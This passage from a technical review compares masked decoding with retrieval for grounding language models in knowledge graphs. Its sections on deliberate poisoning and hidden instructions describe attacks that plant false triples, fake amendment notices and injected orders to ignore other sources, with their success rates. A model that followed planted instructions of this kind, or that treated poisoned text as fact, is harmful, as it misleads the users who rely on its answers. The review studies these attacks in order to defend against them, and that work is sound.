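In real graphs, omissions aren't independent. Li and Song point out that missing one entity can remove its whole neighbourhood. For example, if software doesn't recognise the brand name Daktarin as miconazole, it misses every triple about the drug. An old copy of a graph lacks everything recorded since it was made. Coverage also varies with the source, the language, the kind of relation and how well known an entity is.

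A single path can be more likely to survive when missing triples cluster. Suppose both triples in a path are missing only when software fails to recognise one entity, which happens 10% of the time. The path then survives with probability 0.9, compared with 0.81 if each triple were independently missing 10% of the time. But clustering also makes alternative paths less protective. Two one-triple paths give a coverage of 0.99 if they fail independently, but only 0.9 if both depend on the same entity.

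An average can therefore mislead. A graph that is 90% complete overall could be almost complete for fluconazole and have large gaps for miconazole.

The graph and the model can also lack the same facts. In *Debate over Mixed-knowledge*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that deleting triples at random for a test doesn't reproduce the irregular gaps in real graphs. They built a set of questions from real updates to knowledge instead. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) tried two gap-filling systems on 200 of these questions, which answered 13.5% and 14.5% correctly. The same systems scored between 38% and 68% on questions with randomly deleted triples.

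The new questions need facts from as late as 2025, but both systems use Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024. Parametric knowledge can often replace an old fact that an experimenter has deleted from the graph. It is much less useful for new facts, which real graphs are especially likely to lack.

### "Unknown" as a separate verdict

A mask gives each possible output one of two verdicts, allowed or disallowed. Li and Song distinguish four statuses, each of which describes a claim's relation to the graph rather than its truth:

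| Status | What the graph offers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Reliable evidence for the claim | Fluconazole interacts with warfarin |
| Contradicted | Reliable evidence against it | Fluconazole doesn't interact with warfarin |
| Unsupported | Neither | Miconazole interacts with warfarin; nystatin interacts with warfarin |
| Inexpressible | No way to state the claim | Miconazole gel raises INR more than fluconazole does |

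A mask that allows only paths in the graph blocks contradicted, unsupported and inexpressible claims alike, although they call for different responses. A system can reject a contradicted claim, but it should search again or ask a person about an unsupported one. For an inexpressible claim, it needs a richer schema or a source other than the graph.

Kitzelmann (2026), in *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA*, proposes a check with three verdicts: satisfied, violated and unknown. Software applies it to a list of candidate answers after a model has produced them. If the question requires a relation $r$ between a candidate $x$ and an entity $y$, the verdict is

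$$[r(x, y)] = \begin{cases} \text{satisfied} & \text{if the triple is in the graph} \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the question excludes the relation, the verdict is

$$[\neg r(x, y)] = \begin{cases} \text{violated} & \text{if the triple is in the graph} \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A candidate either satisfies or violates a condition on its type, such as being a drug. The software removes only candidates that violate a condition, then scores the rest by the share of positive conditions they satisfy.

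For the question of which drugs interact with warfarin, this method would keep all three drugs. Fluconazole would score 1 because it is a drug and has the required triple. Miconazole and nystatin would each score 0.5, so a user would see that the graph doesn't establish whether they interact with warfarin.

The method works less well if the dentist asks which drugs treat thrush and don't interact with warfarin. The software removes fluconazole and keeps miconazole and nystatin. A missing triple can never satisfy an exclusion, so exclusions don't count towards the score. Miconazole is a drug and treats thrush, so it gets the same perfect score as nystatin. To prevent a dangerous prescription, the software would have to display "interaction with warfarin: not recorded" beside both names.

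Kitzelmann's experiment shows the same weakness. It used Hetionet, a graph of biomedical facts, and lists that mixed correct answers with deliberately wrong ones. For questions about which compounds treat a disease without causing a given side effect, the check raised precision from 0.17 to 0.62. After Kitzelmann removed 10% of the relevant triples, precision reached only 0.53, because wrong compounds stayed on the list when their side-effect triples were missing. The design guaranteed recall of 1.00 throughout, since every list began with all the correct answers and the software removed only explicit violations.

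### Giving the model a way to decline

The theorem covers only two choices, keeping or rejecting a claim. If the mask allows it, a system can also decline to decide. In the warfarin example, the trie could include "not recorded" as a continuation after "miconazole →".

Even with a "not recorded" option, the model may still write an irrelevant path. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.90 to "interacts", 0.09 to "treats" and 0.01 to "not recorded". The mask removes "interacts", and renormalisation raises the other two to 0.90 and 0.10. The model would then write the irrelevant path about thrush nine times out of ten.

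Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured how a mask affects whether models decline to choose when the list includes "None". The models chose a software tool rather than an entity in a graph, but the limit was of the same kind, a closed list of ten names plus "None". Half of the 400 test items had a suitable tool on the list. Lee gave the same prompt to three small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean. The models answered freely in up to 256 tokens, on one line without a mask, or on one line with a mask.

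The mask lowered the share of correct refusals relative to free answers in five of the six combinations of model and language, and the drop was clear in four. The largest drop was 29.5 points. The share of correctly chosen tools rose in all six combinations. The mask made the models more likely to name a tool, even when none was suitable.

The mask sometimes seemed to improve refusals compared with the one-line limit alone. For the smallest model in Korean, the one-line limit reduced correct refusals by 20.0 points and the mask then raised them by 19.5. Lee checked whether gains like this reflected better judgement, and most of the gain came from formatting. The mask turned 698 wrong responses into correct refusals, but in 545 of those cases the response without the mask had contained no readable answer, so at most 153 could reflect a change of decision.

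Retrieval systems don't readily decline to answer either. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) lets a model answer, ask the user for more information, or abstain. Asking is the right choice when, for instance, someone wants to know about redundancy pay but hasn't said how long they have worked for their employer. Baidya built three retrieval systems without special training, and each abstained on less than 14% of the questions where it should have. More elaborate retrieval didn't solve the problem, and one such system hallucinated more often than the simplest one (51.7% against 42.7%). A 7-billion-parameter model trained to choose among the three options did better, abstaining on 58.1% of the questions where it should have.

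Another approach is to answer only when a confidence score is high enough. Li and Song show that a threshold of 0.9 limits errors to 10% of the answers given if the score is calibrated. In a calibrated score, answers that score 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. A measure of how well an answer fits the graph does not by itself show how likely the answer is to be correct. For example, "Only fluconazole" fits the example graph perfectly under a closed-world reading, but it could be wrong if the graph is missing a fact.

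### Looking for the missing fact elsewhere

A system can also try to fill the gap instead of declining. *Beyond Explicit Edges* (Gao and Metaxas, 2026) presents INSES, a retrieval system that adds temporary links between entities with similar names or descriptions and uses a language model to discard the unhelpful ones. In one example, a link from "Springfield" to "Springfield Illinois" connects facts that the graph had stored under separate entities. If a graph recorded the warfarin interaction under "Daktarin" but not under "miconazole", a similar link could recover it.

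The links last only for one search, because permanent ones could spread errors. In Gao and Metaxas's example, treating "butterflies" and "female butterflies" as equivalent would imply that all butterflies lay eggs.

Software can also predict missing triples from patterns in the graph. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) does this with ComplEx, a model that represents entities and relations as vectors and scores how likely a triple is to be true. The method works well for relations with regular patterns, but it can't distinguish miconazole from nystatin, which look the same in the example graph.

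Kang and colleagues compare their system, TGComplete, with Generate-on-Graph (GoG). When a triple is missing from the graph, GoG has the language model write it from parametric knowledge. TGComplete searches Wikipedia for a passage that states the fact and leaves the gap if it finds none. If it searched medical documents instead, it could use the MHRA notice to fill the miconazole gap, and it should find nothing to support an interaction with nystatin.

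Because the experiment used graphs with known triples deleted, Kang and colleagues could check what each system added. With 40% of the critical triples gone, only 2.6% of GoG's additions on CWQ and 13.5% on WebQSP matched a deleted triple. TGComplete did better, at 15.2% and 21.4%, but most of its additions didn't match either. (An addition that matches no deleted triple may still be true.)

TGComplete also rejected many correct triples. On CWQ, 24% of the triples it rejected were correct, and on WebQSP 50% were, by a looser test that also counts triples still in the graph. This is mainly because such facts often don't appear in any single Wikipedia passage. An exhaustive search of about 6,000 articles found no supporting passage for 76% to 96% of the correct additions. Requiring a passage makes an addition easier for a reader to check, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the addition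 is false. Supporting passages may be more common in medicine, where researchers and regulators write explicitly about drug interactions.

The additions had a limited effect on the final answers. There was no statistically detectable difference in accuracy between the two systems, and more than 95% of GoG's correct answers did not depend on an addition without textual support. On CWQ, about 30% of GoG's correct answers came directly from the model, with no path to them in the graph even after the additions.

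### Tests that delete facts

The published results for DoG, the system whose allowed set grows as the model writes, give little evidence of how it handles facts missing from the graph. Li and colleagues removed the questions whose correct answer was not in the graph, because they wanted to study reasoning over the graph and had found that models otherwise answered from internal knowledge. This left 2,617 CWQ questions, about a quarter fewer than the full test set. The filter checked only for the answer's name, so it would have kept the warfarin question, because miconazole is in the example graph even though its interaction with warfarin isn't.

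Other researchers delete facts on purpose. For each question, *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025) removes up to 60% of the critical triples, along with every other relation between the same pairs of entities. The remaining graph may not contain enough to answer the question, so a low score on this kind of test doesn't necessarily mean poor reasoning.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* with a benchmark called BRINK. They delete a triple only if others in the graph suggest the same fact. In their example, the graph no longer lists Jaxon Bieber as Justin Bieber's brother, but still records Jeremy Bieber as the parent of both. Six retrieval systems, including RoG, GNN-RAG and Think-on-Graph, found the answer less often when the direct triple was missing. The drop was smaller for RoG and GNN-RAG, which were trained on graph questions, than for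 systems without that training. Scores rose considerably when real names replaced random codes for the entities, which suggests that the models relied partly on memory.

A mask would still allow some of these answers. GCR's trie would contain the two-hop path from Justin to Jeremy to Jaxon. However, BRINK also includes a question about the currency of the budget for the film *Annie Hall*. The remaining evidence for that answer is a three-hop path from the film to the United States, to New York and then to the dollar, which is one hop more than GCR allows.

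Some of BRINK's inferences are also uncertain. Under one rule, the uncle of a man's child is the man's brother, but the uncle could be the mother's brother. Zhou and colleagues accept rules whose conclusions appear in the graph in as few as 30% of the cases where the conditions hold, so a system that doesn't make such an inference may be reasoning well.

Which triples are missing matters more than how many. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested 13 systems on 1,050 questions, removing up to 30% of the evidence for each question in four different ways.

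| Triples removed | Change in F1, from best to worst system |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | −1.9 to −12.1 |
| Next to the question's entities but not the answer | +24.1 to −4.2 |
| Those with the most common relations | +5.2 to −11.2 |
| Closest to the answer | −10.3 to −21.3 |

Removing triples around the question's entities sometimes helped, probably because it removed distractions. Removing those closest to the answer hurt every system. Among four models that read the evidence, it lowered scores by an average of 14.4 points on questions with one answer and 30.2 on questions with several. The missing miconazole triple belongs to the harder group, because it touches an answer and the question has more than one.

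Kang and colleagues' results give some idea of how much accuracy a system loses when it must stay within an incomplete graph. They deleted 40% of the critical triples and tested every system with Qwen2.5-7B on 300 questions from each set.

| System | Response to a gap | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Has no graph | 13.0% | 39.7% |
| Think-on-Graph | Searches the remaining triples | 10.7% | 20.7% |
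| GoG | Lets the model write the missing triple | 39.3% | 64.0% |
| TGComplete | Adds a triple only if it finds text to support it | 38.3% | 68.3% |

On WebQSP, Think-on-Graph scored about half as high as the same model without a graph. Think-on-Graph does not use a mask to restrict the model's output, so a system that does could score higher or lower.

None of these three studies tested GCR, DoG or any other system that masks tokens, so they don't show which design handles missing facts better. A direct comparison would need to run both designs with the same model and the same damaged graph, and count omissions, false additions and refusals separately.

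## When the graph or the text behind it is wrong or tampered with

A graph can also contain a false triple. Suppose the builders of the example graph start recording negative results, and the graph gains (miconazole, has no known interaction with, warfarin). This is worse than a missing triple, because a dentist who looks up the pair would be wrongly reassured.

The triple could have got into the graph in four ways. It might be stale, added before the first case reports and never updated. A language model building the graph might have misread a sentence saying that nystatin, unlike miconazole, has no known interaction with warfarin. Software might have attached a true statement about a nystatin product to the entry for miconazole. Or someone might have inserted it on purpose, which researchers call poisoning.

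### One false triple in each design

In graph-guided retrieval, the false triple goes into the prompt with the others. A model that learned of the interaction in training may disregard the triple and answer correctly, or it may follow the triple and tell the dentist the gel is safe. High context adherence makes the wrong answer more likely here, although it helps when the graph is right.

Under a mask, the model can now write the false path, but it cannot write the true one because the graph still lacks (miconazole, interacts with, warfarin). Suppose that after "miconazole →" the model gives a probability of 0.90 to "interacts", 0.08 to "treats" and 0.02 to "has". The mask removes "interacts", and renormalisation raises the other two to 0.80 and 0.20. The false path is now ten times as likely as without the mask, and it passes any check of path validity.

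Adding the true triple would not fully repair this. The mask would then allow both paths and leave the choice to the model, so someone also has to delete the false triple. In GCR, the general model that writes the final answer has no mask and can still reject a false path. A system that shows users only the constrained paths lacks that safeguard.

### Facts that have expired

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) collected 317 facts in medicine, law, software and platform policy that had since been reversed, using dated official sources. It measured how often an outdated document led a model to a wrong answer on a question it had answered correctly without the document. This happened to 30% of answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. (Dell'Oro's altered-graph experiment used an instruction of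 this kind for GCR's final step.)

*HoH* (2025), a benchmark for outdated information, found that retrieving only outdated passages was riskier than retrieving nothing relevant, because models then gave harmful answers with too much confidence. *HoH* used documents. The age of a bare triple is probably harder to judge, since it has no surrounding text to provide clues.

### Errors made while building the graph

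Estimates of how often language models extract false triples vary widely. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) analysed 6,014 triples that a model had extracted for research tasks and found problems in 2.4%. Most of these were relations that the evidence suggested but didn't state. Of all triples, 0.65% had no basis in the evidence, and 0.27% had a distorted direction or meaning.

The result was much worse for medical text. In *GraphMERT*, Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built graphs from research papers on diabetes. The graph from Qwen3-32B, a general language model, scored 40.2% for factuality, while the graph from a model with only 80 million parameters, trained for this task, scored 69.8%. Cleaning the graphs raised the scores to 55.6% and 76.9%. The two studies used different texts and measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a low error rate in one subject can't be assumed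 in another. Belova and colleagues advise against using graphs generated by language models in medicine and law.

An ontology catches some of these errors. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) describes a model that labelled the link between Mozart and Salzburg "notable work" instead of "place of birth". A type check would reject this because a city isn't a work. The same model also confused containing a place with being part of one, and a type check would miss this because both ends are places. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) creates similar errors on purpose to test retrieval systems, for example by replacing an entity with another of the same type or changing "parent" to "child". The false miconazole triple is also well formed.

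Another option is to have a language model score each triple for reliability and drop those with low scores, as *Less is More* (2025) does. But a model that relies on parametric knowledge may also drop a true interaction that was absent from its training data.

### Links to the wrong entity

A system can give a wrong answer even when every triple in its graph is true. *KGVoyager* (2026), which describes a system that explores graphs through queries, classified 156 complete failures. In 29 of them, the system matched part of the question to the wrong item in the graph. In one case, it used the identifier of a different author.

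If the software picks the wrong author, the error does more damage under GCR's mask, because every path the model can write starts from the wrong person. A model that reads a retrieved subgraph can at least respond that the facts don't fit the question.

### Tests of deliberate poisoning

Published tests give the attacker different kinds of access. In *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), the attacker can only add text to the document collection. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the attacker edits existing documents. In *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the attacker adds triples directly to the graph. None of these attackers can change the language model.

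| System | Attacker's access | Amount changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval, medical questions | Adds text | Five short passages per question | 69.5% of attacks succeeded |
| GraphRAG, medical questions | Adds text | Five short passages per question | 58.9% of attacks succeeded |
| GraphRAG, chosen questions | Edits text | 48 of 94,496 words | 93.1% of attacks succeeded |
| GraphRAG, questions in general | Edits text | 60 of 134,072 words | Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% |
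| LightRAG, building regulations | Adds text | Five passages per question | 22% of attacks succeeded |
| RoG, WebQSP | Adds triples | At most 20 per question, beside about 4,200 | F1 fell from 70.3 to 38.1 |
| GCR, WebQSP | Adds triples | At most 20 per question, beside about 4,200 | F1 fell from 71.1 to 63.9 |

The first two rows come from Liang and colleagues, who ran the same attack on both systems. The graph offered some protection because the model that extracted the triples sometimes left out the false statement, and the search favoured well-connected entities, which planted ones usually aren't. But Liang and colleagues also designed an attack for graphs, which planted false relations that several questions depended on and reached success rates of up to 98%. *KEPo* (2026) likewise warns that GraphRAG's resistance to older attacks doesn't make it robust. Its own attack presents false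 claims as the latest development in a series of events.

He found the opposite on UK building guidance. An attack aimed at the graph succeeded on 22 of 150 questions, compared with 33 for one aimed at the text, although He had predicted that the graph would be more vulnerable. An attack counted as successful only if the planted value appeared in the answer and the correct one was missing. With five planted passages, the correct value disappeared from about six in ten answers, whether or not the planted value replaced it.

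Strict scoring can also miss harm. He planted three fake amendment notices, and all 18 answers repeated the false value as current. A typical answer gave the correct stair width of 800 mm as the 2019 rule, then said that a 2026 amendment had changed it to 900 mm. Many such answers counted as correct because they included the true figure. Readers could not detect the errors from the tone either. Under the graph attack, overall accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of strongly worded answers fell by only 4.3 points.

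Wen and colleagues made tiny edits, but their targeted test used single documents, such as a Wikipedia article on the 2007–2008 financial crisis, so no other source could contradict the edited passage. Their broader attack stopped the software from recognising that different mentions referred to the same entity, which broke the graph into disconnected pieces.

### Did the mask protect GCR?

Zhao and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of the two designs. In one of their examples, the question is which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government post. Before the attack, RoG retrieved a path through Chile to Spanish. After it, RoG also retrieved paths listing French, Dutch and Portuguese as official languages of Chile. It answered Italian, German, French and Spanish, leaving out Dutch and Portuguese although nothing in the graph made them less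 credible than French.

This partial resistance was common. RoG and SubgraphRAG, another retrieval system, retrieved at least one false triple for more than 90% of the questions. But on CWQ, SubgraphRAG used a planted answer in only about half the cases where it had retrieved one.

GCR lost far less than RoG, but the mask is unlikely to be the reason, because it allows every false path within two hops. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GCR benefited from having a separate general model choose the final answer, but their own results cast doubt on this. When they gave RoG's paths to GPT-3.5-turbo, which also wrote GCR's final answers, F1 still fell by 36%, compared with 10% for GCR.

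The way each system chooses entities may explain more. RoG plans only the relations, and software then returns every entity that fits them, including false ones. GCR's small model scores whole paths, including the names, so it can pass over a name that it scores as unlikely. The attack also used RoG's own planning model to choose its false paths, which probably made RoG an easier target. G-Retriever, which has no mask, lost only 12%. All these systems used older models, so the losses may be larger or smaller with current ones.

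### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

An attacker can also plant instructions, such as an order to ignore every other source, which is called indirect prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the retrieved text as one sequence of tokens, and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, notes that current models can't reliably tell them apart. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that one planted document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested the whole process, from search to the model's response, and found that planted text reliably came up as the most relevant result even among many harmless documents.

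While a mask is on, it limits what such an instruction can do. If the trie contains only paths from the graph, the model can't write a web link or an invented dose. The instruction can still make one allowed path more likely than another, such as fluconazole's use for thrush over its interaction with warfarin.

Once the software lifts the mask, the model is free to follow a planted instruction. In DoG, this could happen in the comments between triples and in the final answer. GCR's small model reads only the question and the names of its entities, which leaves little room for planted text. But GCR's general model reads the ten paths, which could include an instruction hidden in an entity's name.

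Defences against hidden instructions remain imperfect. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) write in *MINE* that planted instructions often override warnings in the prompt, and that trained detectors need retraining for each new style of attack. Their method favours text relevant to the question instead of looking for attacks. It does not defend against false facts, because a false claim about miconazole and warfarin, for example, would be highly relevant.

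### How far a change in evidence can move the answer

Besides their theorem on missing facts, Li and Song prove a result about stability. They start from the language model's own probability $P_0(\rho)$ for each candidate line of reasoning $\rho$. Each candidate also has an energy $E_R(\rho)$, a penalty that grows as the candidate fits the evidence $R$ less well. The adjusted probability is

$$P_\lambda^R(\rho) = \frac{P_0(\rho)\, e^{-\lambda E_R(\rho)}}{Z_R}$$

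where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the evidence counts and $Z_R$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The penalty for missing support is finite, so it never reduces a candidate's probability to zero.

Now suppose the evidence changes from $R$ to $R'$. Some energies change more than others, and $\omega$ is the gap between the highest and lowest values of the change. Li and Song show that the total variation distance between the old and new probabilities is limited:

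$$\mathrm{TV}(P_\lambda^R, P_\lambda^{R'}) \leq \tanh\left(\frac{\lambda\omega}{2}\right)$$

If $\lambda\omega = 0.2$, the limit is about 0.10, so no answer can gain or lose more than about ten percentage points. For instance, if two answers are equally likely and the change favours one by 0.2, its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

A hard limit corresponds to an infinite penalty, so the bound doesn't apply. Suppose the software requires the model to output a path from miconazole to warfarin, and the graph has only one triple between them. If the triple's relation is "interacts with", the true path has a probability of 1. Changing that relation to "has no known interaction with" lowers the true path's probability to 0 and raises the false path's to 1.

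The bound covers small changes in energy, but a single false triple can change the energy a great deal by making an unsupported claim fully supported. If $\lambda\omega = 4$, the bound is 0.96, which allows almost any change. Raising $\lambda$ makes the answer follow the evidence more closely, so errors in the evidence do more damage.

The result also applies to an idealised model of grounding, with a fixed list of candidates and a known penalty for each. Adding triples to a prompt does not implement this formula, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a retrieval system will be stable. RoG lost nearly half of its F1 with at most 20 false triples per question.

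### Defences that both designs need

Neither design checks whether a triple is true, so both depend on controls applied before the software builds the prompt or the trie. One control is provenance, a record of where each fact came from. He's filter kept text out of the prompt unless it came from a register of official documents. This cut the success rate of the graph attack from 15.7% to 2.3% and raised accuracy on the attacked questions from 42% to 86%, without causing any refusals.

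The filter didn't catch everything, however, because LightRAG also gives the model descriptions of entities and relations, and these don't record their source. In two attacks that He traced, the planted claims got past the filter through these descriptions. A genuine amendment that was missing from the register got through in the same way. Provenance therefore has to cover every triple and description, as well as the documents. Belova and colleagues' method links each triple to the text it came from, so that experts can check and correct it.

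Removing doubtful material seems to work better than labelling it. He's review of earlier work notes that credibility labels only cut the success rate of Liang and colleagues' attack from 89.2% to 45.7%. But removal may also discard true facts that come from unregistered sources.

A low attack rate can also result from refusals to answer. Another of He's defences checked each sentence of an answer against the text it cited. It reduced successful attacks to 4.6%, but it refused to answer 72% of the attacked questions, and accuracy on the other questions fell from 90% to 15%.

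Dates help most when they show when a fact stopped applying. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, dates alone made only a modest difference, but the larger models almost always switched to the right answer if the prompt stated when the old evidence had expired. If each triple has an end date, software can remove expired triples from the prompt or the trie. He's fake amendments show that an attacker can invent a date as easily as a fact, so dates need provenance too.

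Edits also need review. He recommends that organisations admit documents, including official amendments, only through an authenticated and logged process. The filter also compares each document's hash, a code calculated from its contents, with the registered one. This would reveal later edits of the kind Wen and colleagues made, but not edits made before registration. For a drug graph, a pharmacist could approve any change that removes an interaction or records that none exists.

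Agreement between sources is useful only if the sources are independent. With five planted passages per question, the planted text made up about 42% of the references in He's answers, so in a somewhat larger attack, planted references could have outnumbered genuine ones. Counting publishers instead of passages would make this harder. Software that compared the false miconazole triple with both the Irish guideline and the British regulator's notice could detect the conflict and withhold the triple until a pharmacist had checked it.

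## Is the difference one of kind or of degree?

A missing or false triple can cause errors in either design, so the difference between them might be one of degree. On this view, a mask is a very strong form of influence, at the far end of a scale that starts with adding a few facts to a prompt, and developers could get nearly all of its benefits by increasing the influence of retrieved facts on the output. The opposing view is that the difference is one of kind, because a mask does something that no amount of influence can do.

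### The argument for a difference in kind

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) put the opposing view most clearly in *Decode-Time Grammars*, although they write about computer code, not knowledge graphs. They study "ghost references", names in a program that refer to nothing, such as the name of a column that a database doesn't have. Prompting, further training and reweighting can make a ghost reference unlikely, but the model can still write it. A mask removes it from the support set, which contains only continuations with a probability above zero.

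In one test, a model could write any name in place of a database column, and all 90 of its queries referred to a column that didn't exist. A mask that allows only the real columns prevents this error. Stronger models make similar errors. When asked for code in TileLang, a specialised language, DeepSeek-V4-Flash repeatedly wrote `T.Buffer`, a name from a related language, instead of `T.Tensor`.

Applied to knowledge graphs, the argument has four steps:

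1. Retrieved evidence changes the probabilities of outputs but makes none of them impossible.
2. A mask makes some outputs impossible, whatever the model prefers.
3. Making outputs impossible gives a guarantee that people can check, and changing probabilities doesn't.
4. What a system may tell its users depends on the guarantees it has.

If all four are true, the two designs differ in kind because they entitle a system to say different things.

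*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gives a short proof of the guarantee for grammars, and the same reasoning works for paths. At each step, the mask allows a token only if the text with that token added could still become a valid output. It allows the model to stop only when the text is already a valid output. Every finished output is therefore valid. The proof does not depend on the model's quality, so it would hold even for a model that chose among the allowed tokens at random.

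### Ordinary sampling also removes tokens

Retrieval leaves every token with a nonzero probability after the softmax, but software often changes these probabilities before it picks a token. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ likeliest tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both set the probability of every other token to zero.

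In the earlier example, the model named fluconazole, miconazole or nystatin first with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 before retrieval, and 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 after it. With $p = 0.9$, top-p sampling keeps all three drugs before retrieval. After retrieval, it keeps fluconazole and miconazole, which add up to 0.95, and drops nystatin. Adding four triples to the prompt has made it impossible for the answer to start with nystatin, without any mask. (With $p = 0.8$, the software would drop miconazole as well, which is a correct answer.)

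However, this cut-off depends on the probabilities the model assigns. If the model still gave nystatin a probability of 0.20 after reading the triples, the software would keep it. Nobody could tell from the graph alone which answers the software will drop. The claim about retrieval should therefore be narrowed to say that retrieval doesn't make any output impossible just because the graph doesn't contain it, which is enough for the argument.

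### Retrieval decides what the mask allows

How independent a mask is of retrieval depends on how its set of allowed outputs is produced. In GCR, that set comes from a search of the graph, which Luo and colleagues describe as retrieval. They add that a random walk could replace their exhaustive search. The allowed paths would then be chosen at random, and could differ between two runs on the same question.

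Retrieval can also account for much of a mask's benefit. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) limited answers to the names of entities in YAGO, a general knowledge graph. One version allowed about 3.6 million names for every question, and the other allowed only a few candidates that a retriever picked for that question. The table shows F1 scores.

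| Model | No mask | Mask with 3.6 million names | Mask with retrieved names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 20.8 | 29.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 32.3 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

Narrowing the list by retrieval produced about a third of the total gain for the smaller model and about three-quarters for the larger one.

The allowed set can depend on what the model has already written. In the system of Zhang and colleagues, a name becomes valid once the model's program declares it. DoG's allowed set also grows with each triple the model writes. Zhang and colleagues prove that no finite collection of grammars prepared in advance can exclude every ghost reference without also blocking legitimate references, so some dependence of this kind is unavoidable for code.

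The first of two replies is that a mask doesn't need a separate search for each question. *ReFactX* (2025) presents a system that applies a mask drawn from a large knowledge base whenever the model states a fact during its free reasoning. When asked when Danny Boyle was born, the model without the mask would have begun the relation with "born" and produced a false fact. The mask led it to begin with "date", and it reached the correct fact. No retriever selected part of the knowledge base for this question, although people had chosen what went into it.

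The other reply is stronger. If software takes every allowed path from the graph, a bad search can leave out a useful path but can't add one that the graph doesn't contain, so path validity is 100% however good the search is. A bad search does make the allowed paths less relevant and less complete, but those are matters of degree.

### A mask as an infinite penalty

The most serious objection comes from Li and Song, who show that a hard limit is what a growing penalty approaches. Take their formula for adjusting the model's probabilities, and give each output an energy of 0 if the graph allows it and $M$ if it doesn't. Let $u$ be the share of the model's own probability that lies on disallowed outputs. After the adjustment, that share is

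$$\frac{u\,e^{-\lambda M}}{(1-u) + u\,e^{-\lambda M}}$$

As the penalty $\lambda M$ grows, this share approaches zero, and the adjusted distribution approaches the model's original distribution conditioned on the allowed set. The table gives the share for models that start with 50% and 99% of their probability on disallowed outputs.

| Penalty $\lambda M$ | Share left if $u = 0.5$ | Share left if $u = 0.99$ |
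|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 83% |
| 10 | 45 in a million | 4,474 in a million |
| 20 | 0.002 in a million | 0.2 in a million |
| Infinite | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, raising the penalty from 0 to 3 removes most of the disallowed outputs. Raising it from 10 to infinity, which makes it a hard limit, removes the remaining 45 per million answers. A dentist who asked 100 questions a day would see a disallowed answer about once in seven months with a penalty of 10, and never with a hard limit. The important difference between the designs probably does not lie in that last step.

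Masking and reweighting are also mathematically related. Li and Song prove that their formula gives the best trade-off between keeping the average penalty low and staying close to the model's own distribution, as measured by KL divergence. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) similarly describes masking as a series of projections, each moving to the nearest distribution that obeys the constraint. Even a mask can change the model's distribution by a little or a lot. If the model gives the allowed tokens a total probability of $\alpha$, the distance moved is $-\ln \alpha$. In the earlier example, where only 10% of the model's probability after "miconazole" led to a valid path, the distance is 2.3. If the model had given the valid continuation 99%, it would be 0.01.

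This objection has a technical gap, because Li and Song's limit is conditioning, which gives different probabilities from masking one token at a time, as in the earlier drug example. The gap is easy to close by subtracting $M$ from the score of every disallowed token instead of penalising whole outputs. As $M$ grows, the softmax converges to the masked softmax, so the mask is the end of a slightly different scale, one of penalties on tokens.

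### What changes at the end of the scale

A limit can have properties that its approximations lack. For example, a circle has no corners, although it is the limit of regular polygons with more and more sides. Similarly, Li and Song prove that a finite penalty never reduces the probability of a possible output to zero, while hard conditioning does so for every output outside the allowed set. They say the hard limit "changes posterior support".

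Whether this property matters in practice depends on how much is known about the model. As the right-hand column of the table shows, a seemingly large penalty can be almost useless when the model strongly prefers a disallowed output. To bring the disallowed share below one half, the penalty has to exceed $\ln(u/(1-u))$, which is 4.6 when $u = 0.99$. Some finite penalty is large enough for any one model and question, but no single finite penalty is large enough for all of them, whereas a mask works in every case.

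That is an advantage when a system's model or inputs change. A developer who chose a penalty by testing one model would have to retest the penalty after every update, and an attacker who can add text to the prompt can raise $u$. The proof for the mask holds in both cases, provided that the software applies the mask correctly and nobody has tampered with the graph.

Masks vary in strictness. Zhang and colleagues rank theirs in four levels: the first allows any well-formed name, the second only names that exist, the third only names of the right type, and the fourth a single name. They measure the freedom a mask leaves by adding up $\log_2$ of the number of allowed tokens at each step. In the example trie, the path from fluconazole to warfarin involves a choice of three tokens and then a choice of two, which comes to 2.6 bits. Nine unrestricted tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256 would come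 to about 153 bits. Strictness is therefore a matter of degree, but the guarantee against ghost references is all or nothing, and it starts at the second level.

A retrieval system without a mask could also guarantee that every path reaching the user is in the graph, by using rejection sampling to discard any path that isn't.

### Does a prompt act as a penalty?

The objection from penalties has another weakness. It places masking on the same scale as reweighting, but retrieval belongs on that scale only if adding triples to a prompt reweights answers as the formula describes, which nobody has shown.

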